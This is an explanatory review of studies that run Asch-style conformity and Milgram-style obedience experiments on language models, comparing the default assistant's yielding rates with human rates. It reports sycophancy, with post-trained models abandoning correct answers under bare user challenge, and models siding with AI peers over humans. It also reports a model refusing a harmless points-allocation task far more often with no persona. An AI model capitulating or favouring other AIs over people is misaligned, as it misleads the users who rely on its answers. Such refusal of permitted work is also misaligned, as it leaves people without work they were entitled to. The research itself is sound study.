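# The default AI assistant as a simulated character in conformity and obedience experiments

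## What does it mean to treat the default assistant as one more character?

Conformity experiments measure how far people yield to a group that disagrees with them, and obedience experiments measure how far they follow orders from someone in authority. Researchers still model these experiments on two studies from the middle of the twentieth century. In Solomon Asch's study, students matched the lengths of lines. In Stanley Milgram's, men from the New Haven area believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. Researchers now run both kinds of experiment on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

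Experimenters often begin by telling the model which character to play. They might write that the model is a 60-year-old farmer, describe the lines to be judged, add other participants' wrong answers, and record the farmer's reply. Over many trials this gives a yielding rate, the share of trials on which the subject gives way to the group. If the experimenters leave the farmer out, the model still replies as somebody, a courteous, orderly respondent inclined to describe itself as an AI. That respondent also has a yielding rate, which can be compared numerically with the farmer's. Whether the comparison means anything depends on who or what is answering when nobody has assigned a character, which depends on how developers build an assistant.

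### From text predictor to assistant

Developers pre-train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well which token (a word or part of one) comes next. The result is called a base model. If it is given the first page of a detective story, it writes the second. If it is given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Assistant Axis* that this kind of prediction already lets a model play different characters, since predicting what a character would say is much the same as speaking for that character.

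Post-training is the later training that turns the predictor into an assistant. According to Lu and colleagues, it may include example conversations for the model to copy, practice answers scored by a second model that has learned human preferences, and training against a written specification of good conduct. Developers lay out the exchange as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model learns to write the assistant's lines. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), a set of course notes, traces the target to 2021, when the AI company Anthropic settled on three traits: helpful, honest and harmless. According to the notes, the methods leading laboratories now use to shape an assistant's personality are largely missing from the public literature. When a developer releases both the base model and the finished assistant, outsiders can compare them, but they can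 seldom tell which step of post-training caused the differences.

A system prompt is text that a developer or experimenter puts before the conversation to set the model's role, task or reply format. It does not change the model's parameters. A persona prompt is an instruction, usually in the system prompt, to answer as a described person. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used the simplest form, "You are a" followed by one of 162 labels, such as "basketball player" or "Fidel Castro". *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a longer template that describes a person along six demographic dimensions, asks the model to keep closely to that person's perspective, and allows only the number of the chosen option as a reply. Prompts like these create demographic personas. A trait persona gives a temperament instead, as when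 Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, describes the subject as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly".

Removing the persona prompt deletes a few sentences of text but leaves the post-training in place, because it is in the model's parameters. A "no persona" condition therefore tests the default assistant, which is the post-trained model answering with no character assigned to it. Testing a respondent without that training requires the base model.

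Some researchers think the default assistant is itself a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) takes a similar view of models that absorbed traits from third-person stories about humans, and describes the assistant as "just another character" for the model.

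Lu and colleagues measured where the default assistant sits among other characters. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and recorded each model's average internal activity in each role. For the default assistant, they used four prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and one run with no system prompt. The roles differed most along a single dimension, with bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was well inside the range on the next nine dimensions. The team found nearly identical dimensions when they ran the same responses through the base version of Gemma. This suggests that the range of characters predates post-training, although the post-trained model had written the text that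 the base model was processing.

The assistant and a ghost can therefore be placed on the same scale, with the assistant near one end. But the scale is based on internal activity during ordinary questions, so a role near the assistant on it won't necessarily yield as often as the assistant does when a group contradicts it.

### Three ways of assigning no character

To test the default assistant, experimenters can send no system prompt, send "You are a helpful assistant", or tell the model that it is taking part in a study. Papers tend to call any of these the baseline.

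For ordinary question-answering, the choice between an empty prompt and a "helpful assistant" prompt matters little. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested seven models with an empty prompt, 30 wordings of "helpful assistant" and 162 personas. The assistant wordings scored close to the empty prompt, while the persona scores varied more widely. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart. GPT-4 varied much less, with an average gap of 4.58 points across the datasets. These results cover only accuracy when nobody disputes the model's answers, and two prompts that give the same accuracy could still give different yielding rates.

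*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) builds its personas out of the assistant prompt. The baseline is "You are a helpful assistant", and the old person is "a helpful elderly assistant". Only one word separates the two prompts, which puts the default and the persona on the same scale. But the model may then be simulating an assistant with an age attached rather than an old person.

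A study prompt can change the assistant's situation even when it assigns no persona. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran conformity tests on 12 models. Their neutral baseline opens with "You are participating in a study about answering multiple-choice questions", followed by instructions to be precise and confident. The model then sees the answers of "Participant 1", "Participant 2" and so on. It isn't given a persona or called an assistant, and the request for confidence could make it less willing to change its answers. Soffer and colleagues also acknowledge that models may assume unlabelled participants are human. In another condition they add "You are an AI assistant taking part in a group study alongside other participants", which restores the assistant's identity and also presents the other participants as fellow AIs or humans. Both conditions measure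 the assistant's conformity in some sense, but in different social situations.

Bose's experiments show how much such wording can affect results. He gave models the same line-matching task, with no persona, in two versions. In the blind version, the prompt presents a routine group task; in the named version, it states that the model is taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment. The change hardly affected two of his three models, but the third, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, went from never following the wrong majority to following it most of the time.

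Bose also found a case in which the model with no persona behaved differently from both characters he tried. The task was to divide points between two groups whose members shared only a supposed taste for Klee or for Kandinsky. With no persona, and with the experiment named, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8 per cent of the time. It refused 2.5 per cent of the time with an agreeable persona and 1.9 per cent with a disagreeable one. The default's refusal rate was far above both, whereas it might have fallen about midway between them if the default were a blank that the persona prompt fills in. He notes that he tested only these two personas, and that a bare name with no traits might have the same effect.

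### Asch's line task

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) brought seven to nine male college students into a classroom for what he called an experiment in visual judgment. The experimenter showed them two white cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three. One of the three lines matched the single line in length, and the other two differed from it by three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters. The students said aloud, in seating order, which line they thought matched.

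In Asch's experiment, a group of students all agreed for the first two rounds. On the third, all but one gave the same wrong answer, as the experimenter had coached them to do. The remaining student did not know about the arrangement. He sat near the end of the row, so he answered after hearing nearly everyone contradict what he saw. The majority answered wrongly on 12 of the 18 trials, called the critical trials, and correctly on the rest so that he would not suspect collusion. If he did show suspicion, Asch stopped the experiment and left out the result.

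These experiments work only if the task is easy. People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Because this solo error rate is so low, an experimenter can attribute wrong answers in a group to the group's influence.

A language model that reads only text cannot see cards, so Soffer and colleagues draw the lines as rows of equals signs, four to each unit of length. They first ask the model each question without other participants and keep only the items it gets right. Then, in a new conversation, they show it the same item followed by the answers of seven scripted participants, who all give the same wrong letter. They measure conformity as the share of scorable trials on which the model switches to that letter. A switch to a third option counts as a scorable trial but not as conformity.

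When Asch's experiment is run on a model, nobody speaks aloud and the model carries no memory from one trial to the next, whereas Asch's subject endured the disagreement a dozen times in front of the same people. The lack of memory lets researchers repeat a question many times, which they couldn't do with a human subject without the subject remembering the last reply. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) uses this method to compare the spread of a model's answers before and after it sees a manufactured consensus.

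### Milgram's shock procedure

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50, through newspaper advertisements and by mail, for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale. Each received $4.50 just for coming. Each man met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a supposed second volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant who was Milgram's accomplice. The two drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips were marked "Teacher", so the accomplice always became the learner.

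The subject watched the learner being strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist, then sat down at a shock generator in the next room. Its 30 switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and, for the last two, "XXX". The subject received one real shock of 45 volts as a sample. Then he read word pairs to the learner, tested him on them, and gave a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch and announcing the voltage each time.

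The learner received no shocks. He gave about three wrong answers for each right one, following a set schedule, and made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the subject to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

Whenever the subject balked, the experimenter used four fixed replies in order, moving to the next only if the last had failed:

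1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

A refusal after the fourth prod ended the session. The subject's score was the highest shock he gave, from 0 to 30. Milgram called those who gave all 30 shocks obedient and everyone else defiant.

Milgram's procedure is easier to turn into text than Asch's because most of it is already scripted. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) gave the model free-response and two-choice prompts at each of the 30 shock levels, and used a separate step to classify each free response as a shock or a refusal. The model was simulating human participants, so the study measures how well a model can portray Milgram's volunteers and does not include the default assistant.

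### Who applies the pressure

In Asch's classroom experiment, the pressure comes from a unanimous group of equals. Nobody asks the subject to agree, but he can see that he will stand alone if he doesn't. In Milgram's experiment, the experimenter repeatedly asks the subject to act, and the subject can deliver the shocks while believing throughout that they are wrong. Researchers therefore call the first conformity to a group and the second obedience to an authority.

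Chat assistants also face pressure from users who object to their answers, which has no exact counterpart in either experiment. Withdrawing an answer because the user objects is called capitulation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that this is harmful because a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least able to notice that the retraction is wrong. Capitulation is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the cost of accuracy. Another form is deference to a claim, where the user asserts an answer before the model has given one and the model moves towards it.

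The sources of pressure can mix. Some of Asch's subjects told him that they had gone along with the group so as not to spoil his results, which looks more like a favour to the experimenter than conformity to fellow students. The mixing goes further for a language model, because the peers' answers in the study by Soffer and colleagues arrive inside the user's own message. A model that habitually trusts whatever the user writes might follow the group for that reason alone. Soffer and colleagues think this is an unlikely explanation of conformity. They argue that a peer is a third party and the model gains nothing from its approval, and that a wish to please would not explain why their models agreed less with a group once it had a label as empty as "Green". *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) also separates pressure from human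 users and pressure from peer models.

### Imitation or training

It is not obvious why a language model should yield to any of them, since it has no reputation to protect and no place in a group to lose. One explanation is that people in its training text side with their friends, defer to officials and back down in arguments, and a model that has learned to predict what people write will reproduce the habit without the motive. Soffer and colleagues favour this explanation for the group effects they found. If it is right, base models should yield too, and how much a model yields should depend on whom it is portraying.

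The other explanation is that post-training instils the disposition. Soffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the human preferences used for training favoured sycophantic answers, and a model rewarded for pleasing raters may learn to give way to whoever is talking to it. If so, the assistant should yield more than its base model does, and more readily to users than to peers. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* raises a similar question about why assistants seem human at all, and says there is "some truth" to the guess that developers simply train them to.

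*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions under two kinds of pressure. When the prompt already contained somebody's claim about the answer, the base models moved towards it, and they gave some sources more weight than others. Post-training enlarged these differences and mostly kept their direction. When the model had already answered and was challenged without a reason or an alternative, the base models largely kept their answers, except on one set of two-option questions. Every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its base did. Deference to a claim thus seems to come from the pretraining text, while post-training seems to have added the tendency to give in to a bare challenge.

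*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) complicates the division. Its base model, OLMo-3 7B, dropped its answer far more often after the user stated an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. An opposing opinion is a claim as well as an objection, so the model may have been deferring to what the user asserted, giving little weight to having already answered.

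## Which human rates can the assistant be compared with?

To call an assistant's yielding rate high or low, a researcher needs a human rate measured in the same way. Writers usually cite two human rates, a third for conformity, from Asch, and two thirds for obedience, from Milgram. Asch's figure is the share of answers that matched the group's wrong one, though writers usually report it as the share of people who conformed. Both rates changed a lot when the experimenters changed the situation.

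### How often people follow a wrong majority

Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) gives the full results for 123 students at three American colleges, who answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. The rate was 33.4 per cent at a small private college, 39.3 per cent at a teachers college and 43.0 per cent at a large city college, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Another 37 students judged the same lines without hearing anyone else's answer and answered wrongly 0.7 per cent of the time.

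The error rate also depended on which lines the students compared. On the first critical trial 17.1 per cent answered wrongly, and on the fourth 54.5 per cent. Asch showed every comparison twice, and for four of the six comparisons the two error rates were nearly the same. A different selection of lines would therefore have given a different overall error rate for the same students.

A single dissenter made a larger difference. Soffer and colleagues report that in an earlier series of Asch's experiments, people followed the majority about 32 per cent of the time, but only 5.5 per cent of the time when one other participant gave the correct answer.

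In their meta-analysis *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's line task on 4,627 people in 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people are expected to put the group's goals before their own. For each experiment, they took the difference in average errors between people in a group and people alone, and divided it by the standard deviation of the errors made in the group. Asch's 1956 students averaged 4.41 errors out of 12 in a group, with a standard deviation of about 3.8, against 0.08 for students working alone, so the effect is roughly 1.1 standard deviations. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), cite the same meta-analysis for an average error rate of 25 per cent over 44 strict replications.

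Individual replications vary widely around that average. Bond and Smith put the 95 per cent confidence interval on one of Asch's early figures at plus or minus 10 points, so even an exact repetition could differ by that much through chance. They also mention studies that differed by more, including a British team that could not reproduce Asch's result with students around 1980 and a Canadian variant from 1990 that found no conformity.

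Franzen and Mader ran their own version of Asch's experiment at the University of Bern. They seated each student among five confederates, who gave the wrong answer on six of ten line tasks. Of the 202 students they analysed, 99 received only a flat fee and followed the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, with rates from 10 to 47 per cent on single trials. The other 103 also earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and they followed the wrong answer 25 per cent of the time. These figures exclude three students who recognised Asch's experiment or suspected the confederates. Excluding another 24 who had guessed that the study was about group pressure or conformity did not substantially change the results.

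They also asked the students five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and report a conformity rate of 38 per cent. This is the average gap in answers between students whose group had said yes and students whose group had said no, so it combines the pull in both directions. Nobody answered the questions alone. The figure shouldn't go in the same column as the 33 per cent.

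There is also no single human rate for a group of equals, because conformity depends on who the equals are. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and others in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when nobody's group membership was mentioned. The rate was 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another. A model that yields on 10 per cent of trials would look unusually independent compared with the 32 per cent rate but ordinary compared with the 8 per cent rate.

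Almost all of these people sat in a room with the majority or in a booth nearby. Bond and Smith left out experiments in which subjects only received the supposed answers of people who had done the task earlier and left. Those experiments resemble a model's situation more closely than Asch's do. Bond and Smith also cite evidence that people conform more face to face than in booths. The familiar figures may therefore be somewhat too high for a fair comparison with a model that reads its peers' answers in a prompt.

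### How often people obey an experimenter

In the experiment that Milgram published in 1963, 26 of the 40 men, or 65 per cent, continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. He had asked 14 Yale seniors to predict how a hundred Americans would behave, and none guessed that more than three would reach 450 volts.

Those 40 men made up one of 23 groups, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) gives the counts for all of them. When the subject only read out the words while a confederate worked the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When two confederates posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, 4 of 40 continued to the end. When the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 did. Over the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to the maximum, 43.6 per cent of 740 people obeyed. In the other two, obeying the experimenter meant stopping, and all 40 people stopped.

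Human obedience rates vary partly because of chance and the choice of actors. Milgram ran one version of the procedure twice, with different actors as learner and experimenter, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed to the end the first time and 20 of 40 the second. With samples this small, a model's rate would have to be far from 65 per cent before we could conclude that it differed from the human rate.

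Later researchers have mostly not repeated Milgram's full procedure. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication ended each session once the subject had decided whether to go beyond 150 volts, so it has no obedience rate for 450 volts.

The word "obedient" has also become harder to use. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked the archived tapes of 136 sessions, from four conditions close to the standard one, to see whether each subject had carried out the whole task. For every shock, the subject was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of the subjects who reached the maximum had followed all five steps throughout. On average, they broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6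 per cent for those who eventually refused.

The most common procedural breach among obedient subjects was reading the next question while the learner was still shouting, so he could not answer and received another shock. According to Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, a commentary on the study, obedient subjects did this in 28.7 per cent of sequences with a protest, and defiant subjects did it in 9.4 per cent. Seven defiant subjects made no procedural mistakes before they refused.

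Kaposi and Sumeghy interpret these lapses as a collapse of the scientific purpose that was supposed to justify the shocks, made worse by an experimenter who rarely corrected anyone. They acknowledge that the tapes don't show why people lapsed, and that anxiety or forgetfulness could be the reason. The lapses don't change the number of people who pressed the last switch, but many of those people were neglecting the rest of their instructions. A model that carried out every step through all 30 levels would be following orders more completely than any obedient subject on those tapes.

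### Subtracting what happens without pressure

Models often face harder questions than Asch's lines, and then some of their "conforming" answers are plain mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 100 three-option questions alone and gets 80 right. Of its 20 wrong answers, 10 match the wrong option that the scripted group will later choose, and 10 are the other wrong option. The experimenter then adds the group's answers to the prompt, and the model gives the group's answer on 40 questions. The raw conformity rate is 40 per cent, but if the 10 answers that already matched the group's stay the same, the group has changed only 30 of the model's answers.

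Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong alone and 40 wrong when a group gives wrong answers. There are two reasonable ways to report the 30 extra errors. The first is to subtract the solo error rate, which gives 30 per cent of all the questions. The second is to count only the 90 questions that the model got right alone. If all 30 extra errors are on those questions, the rate is 30 out of 90, or about 33 per cent. The gap between the two results grows with the solo error rate. For Asch's students, both methods give about 36 per cent.

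Solo errors were usually close to zero, but Bond and Smith subtracted them in every experiment because they were appreciably higher in two. Franzen and Mader had no students judging alone, so nobody can correct their 33 per cent this way. Some of their lines differed only slightly in length, so a few of the errors may have been misjudgments rather than conformity.

Obedience rates need the same correction, which can be made with one of Milgram's variants. When the experimenter let subjects choose the voltage for each wrong answer, 1 person in 40 went to the maximum. In the otherwise similar condition with orders, 25 of 40 (62.5%) did. The orders therefore account for about 60 of the 62.5 percentage points. A model that would give the highest shock without being told to isn't being obedient when it gives that shock under instruction.

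### Trials, people and runs

Asch's 36.8 per cent is a share of answers. Of the 123 students, 29 never went along with the majority, 94 did so at least once, and 6 of those did so on all 12 critical trials. The same data can therefore give a conformity rate of 37, 76 or 5 per cent. The median student erred on three of the 12 trials.

Bond and Smith remark that readers often misinterpret the per-trial figure, and specialists do too. Franzen and Mader write in their introduction that 35 per cent of Asch's subjects followed the group, though a few pages later they correctly give the figure as an error rate. Textbooks tend to report the more dramatic number. The British Psychological Society describes a survey in which sixteen textbooks mentioned the roughly 75 per cent of subjects who yielded at least once, and none mentioned the 95 per cent who resisted at least once.

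Milgram's 65 per cent is the share of people who gave every shock, and each person faced up to 30 decisions. His table of break-off points shows that they gave 1,080 of a possible 1,200 shocks, or 90 per cent. Because people who refused faced no further decisions, they actually faced only 1,094 and complied in almost 99 per cent of them. An experimenter who prompts a model separately at each voltage and reports the share of prompts on which it gives the shock should compare the result with one of these higher figures. Comparing it with 65 per cent would make an ordinarily compliant model look unusually obedient.

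Repeated runs of one model can also match the average human rate without reproducing the differences between people. Suppose a model has a 37 per cent chance of yielding on each critical trial, and an experimenter puts it through Asch's 12 trials 123 times, starting afresh each time. Its average will match that of Asch's students. But its chance of getting through all 12 trials without yielding is only about 0.4 per cent (0.63 to the power of 12), so the experimenter should expect fewer than one such run in 123. Among Asch's students, 29 never yielded. Runs in which the model yielded on all 12 trials would be rarer still, but six of the students did so.

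The distributions differ because some of Asch's students were inclined to stand their ground and others to give way, while the runs are repeated draws from a single respondent. The spread of the runs reflects how much chance goes into the model's choice of words, which the experimenter partly controls through a setting called temperature. At a low enough temperature, all 123 runs may come out nearly the same, but that would not show whether models are more uniform than people.

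More runs make the estimate for a given model and prompt more precise, but they don't produce a sample of a population. A confidence interval calculated from 1,000 runs therefore differs in kind from Bond and Smith's plus or minus 10 points, which reflects chance variation in which people took part. Soffer and colleagues treat each of their 12 models as one subject when they test for significance. This is closer to what psychologists do with people, though 12 is a small sample, and models trained on much the same text are hardly independent of each other.

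### Figures for later comparisons

An assistant that faces a unanimous group of unlabelled peers can be compared with humans who conform on about 25 to 37 per cent of critical trials. Subtracting solo errors lowers the top of that range by less than one percentage point. If the prompt gives the peers a group identity, the human rates are 58 per cent when the peers belong to the subject's own group and 8 per cent when they belong to another. If one peer answers correctly, the human rate is 5.5 per cent. These are all shares of trials, so a paper that reports the share of subjects who ever yield can instead be compared with the human figure of 76 per cent, which comes from a session with 12 critical trials.

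An assistant ordered to give shocks can be compared with the 50 to 65 per cent of people who went to the maximum in the Yale conditions closest to Milgram's published one. Across all the variants, the rate ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40, so almost any rate a model produces will fall inside that range. A useful comparison therefore has to name the variant, including whether the learner could be heard, whether anyone else refused, and who worked the switches.

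## How often does the assistant follow a unanimous wrong majority?

Soffer and colleagues ran the closest copy of Asch's experiment on an assistant with no assigned character. They tested 12 post-trained, open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, on 100 critical trials of each of nine tasks, and had to reply with only a letter. On average the models switched to the group's answer on 13.3 per cent of trials, well under half the rate for Asch's 1956 students.

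Of the nine tasks, one was a text version of Asch's line-matching test, four tested school and college science, and four required several steps of deduction.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the twelve models, followed the group 40.8 per cent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Without it, the average drops to about 10.8 per cent. The four models with 27 billion parameters or more followed the group on 7.1 per cent of trials in eight of the tasks.

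On the line-comparison task, which people find trivial, five of the 12 models followed the group more than 32 per cent of the time, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models struggle to compare these rows of equals signs even when nobody else has answered. The two smallest got 48 per cent right alone, against 96 per cent for the four largest. Scoring only the items that a model gets right alone does not fully remove this problem, because a model choosing among three lines gets some right by luck. If the two smallest models either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew about 22 per cent of the items and guessed another 26 per cent correctly, so more than half of their scored trials started from a lucky guess. When a model that guessed switches to the group's answer, the switch is weak evidence of social pressure, because the model had no judgment to abandon.

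The rate halved from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Among the four largest models, it fell to 2.6 per cent. No model followed the group more than 32 per cent of the time on any of the eight tasks without lines, and only two still exceeded that rate on the tasks with lines. Chat assistants normally explain themselves unless someone tells them not to, so the lower rate is probably closer to their ordinary behaviour.

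### Telling the model that it is an AI assistant

When the prompt called each model an AI assistant and labelled its peers, the models followed seven wrong AI peers on 17.4 per cent of trials, significantly more often than they followed unlabelled peers (13.3 per cent). They followed seven wrong humans on 11.8 per cent of trials, which was not significantly different from the rate for unlabelled peers.

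Calling the model an assistant therefore made no clear difference when the peers were human. The design has no condition in which the model is an AI assistant and the peers have no labels, so it can't separate the effects of the model's own label and the peers' labels. The results do show that the assistant gives more weight to other AIs than to people. When one human gave the right answer against six wrong AI assistants, the models sided with the AIs on 20.0 per cent of trials, slightly more often than when all seven peers were AIs. Reasoning removed most of this effect, lowering the rates to 8.1 per cent with AI peers and 7.4 per cent with human peers. With reasoning, a lone human with the right answer also lowered the rate a little.

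Soffer and colleagues can't tell whether training produced this preference. They point out that developers publish a good deal about how a model should treat its users but much less about how far it should trust another AI that disagrees with it.

Other descriptions of the peers changed the rate further. In one set of trials, the prompt said whether each participant was safety-certified, for example by having passed an audit. Models described as certified followed a wrong certified majority 23.5 per cent of the time. When a single uncertified peer gave the right answer, they followed the majority 35.8 per cent of the time. That is close to Asch's 36.8 per cent, and the prompt gave the model no persona beyond a sentence about its credentials.

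### Harder questions

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) found higher rates with a plain assistant prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". It tested 11 models on BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that need careful reasoning or close reading. The models answered the questions alone, then again after six peers had all given a wrong answer. For the largest model in each of five series, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong averaged 23.5 per cent, ranging from 10.0 for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7 for Gemma 2 27B.

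Smaller models were much less predictable. When its peers were unanimously wrong, Qwen2 7B gave a wrong answer on 95.3 per cent of the questions it had got right alone. When they were unanimously right, it corrected 98.7 per cent of its mistakes. The high error rate therefore seems to reflect a tendency to copy the group's answer, right or wrong, more than a particular tendency to adopt wrong answers.

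Scoring explains part of the gap between BenchForm and the 13.3 per cent. Soffer and colleagues count only a switch to the group's letter, whereas Weng and colleagues count any wrong answer. Under pressure, Llama 3 70B got 14.7 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong, yet its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. It must also have corrected many of its earlier mistakes, although its peers offered only wrong answers. Some of the 14.7 per cent is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency between attempts.

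Weng and colleagues also gave the models a history with their peers. As in Asch's classroom, the peers first answered correctly, here for up to five rounds, and then wrongly in the last. The average rate rose to 31.3 per cent. When the peers were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last, the models missed 47.2 per cent of the questions they could answer alone. They had learned to distrust the group and rejected its answer even though it matched their own.

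Asking the models to double-check their answers did not reliably reduce conformity. In the version with trustworthy peers, it cut the conformity rate for Llama 3 70B from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent but raised it for Qwen2 72B from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent, because Qwen2 tended to drop its own answer on reflection and join the majority. Weng and colleagues also asked each model why it had gone along with its peers in selected cases. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260.

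GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, yielded on 24.4 per cent of BenchForm's questions but did much worse on medical ones. Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues had it compare circles, identify brain tumours and make psychiatric assessments from children's drawings in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*. It got everything right alone, but after five peers gave wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent on the circles, 40 per cent on the tumours and zero on the drawings. The abstract describes standardised prompts and mentions no persona, so these are probably the default assistant's rates.

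There were only ten trials for each task and type of pressure. Five errors in ten are compatible with a true error rate from about 19 to 81 per cent, so the results for the circles and the tumours can't really be distinguished. The psychiatric result is harder to attribute to chance, since ten errors in ten imply a true error rate of at least about 69 per cent. GPT-4o also got every drawing wrong when some of the peers were right, which suggests that it had little confidence in its solo answers.

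Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 open-weight models on images of lines, colours and boxes of dots. Each image had a reference and two options. To control difficulty, they kept only images on which a model was certain of the right answer when alone. The basic prompt had no persona, only the image, the question and up to ten replies from earlier participants, and the model had to answer with one letter. The researchers measured conformity as the probability the model gave to the wrong letter.

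Some models became almost certain to give the wrong answer as the group grew. Most yielded more with every added peer, whereas people's conformity levels off after three or four peers. A few of the larger models levelled off too. Bellina and colleagues then made the colours more similar. Qwen2.5 32B conformed more as the colours became harder to tell apart (rank correlation 0.97), although it could still answer correctly for every image when asked alone.

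The design gives higher rates than Soffer's for reasons unrelated to the assistant's character. With only two options, any wrong answer matches the group's, and a one-letter reply leaves no room for reasoning. But most models conformed more when they were told that the other participants would see their answer, by almost 20 points for Gemma 3 27B. This suggests that uncertainty isn't the only cause, since being seen gives a model no new information about a colour.

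One result from Bellina and colleagues seems to contradict the preference for AI peers. Models followed "chatbots" less than they followed unspecified participants, and scientists, police officers and judges more. But the prompt didn't tell the model what it was, while Soffer and colleagues told it that the AI peers were assistants "like you". A model may generally give a chatbot's opinion little weight and still side with AIs when the prompt groups it with them.

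### How close the wrong answer is to the model's own

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou kept the question the same and changed the group's answer. They tested six frontier models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each trial was a new chat with a single user message and no persona.

The researchers first asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, such as one about the destruction of a rainforest that went ahead despite protests. GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word for that blank was "relentless". Any word a model wrote at least five times counted as preferred. Another model then supplied words the first had never written, which were near, medium or far in meaning from its most frequent word. The tested model then chose among four options, two words under comparison and two fillers. It did this 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing one, two,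 five or ten participants who had all picked whichever of the two words it chose less often alone.

When the group of ten backed another of the model's preferred words over its favourite, that word's share of answers rose by 49 percentage points. The share rose by 30 points for a near word that the model had never written, 24 for a medium one and zero for a far one. No model shifted by more than 2 points towards a far word. A single participant moved the models 22 points towards another preferred word, and ten participants had about the same effect as five.

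One explanation is firmness, or how far a model's own answer leads the rival answer before any pressure is applied. Pressure has only a small lead to overcome in a model that already writes both words, but a large one in a model that would never write the rival. The comparison between a near word and a medium word also fits this explanation. The model's favourite word was not an option there, so its lead was presumably smaller, and the shift was 43 points.

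Bellina and colleagues, however, found that a model's confidence did not predict how much it conformed. They measured confidence as the raw score the model gave the correct option, before it converted the scores into probabilities. That score doesn't show how far the correct option was ahead of the wrong one, so their result is not strong evidence against the idea that firmness reduces conformity.

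The shifts also can't be compared with Asch's 36.8 per cent yielding rate. Several words can fit the blank in a sentence, so a model that moves from one acceptable word to another has not made a mistake. The frontier models did not yield on the far words, the study's closest equivalent to Asch's wrong lines. On the preferred words, they shifted by between 33 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 73 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

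Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that small, plausible steps would mislead a model more effectively than many agents insisting on something far-fetched. They did not test a sequence of steps, but the fall from 49 points to zero makes the idea credible.

### Going along with a norm

The highest conformity rates come from agents that were not the default assistant. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 copies of a model into a group discussion of a rule, such as a neighbourhood plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Each agent had a name, a short background and a private opinion. Sixteen opposed the rule and four supported it. The prompt told the opponents that most people seemed to be in favour, and that their goal was to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

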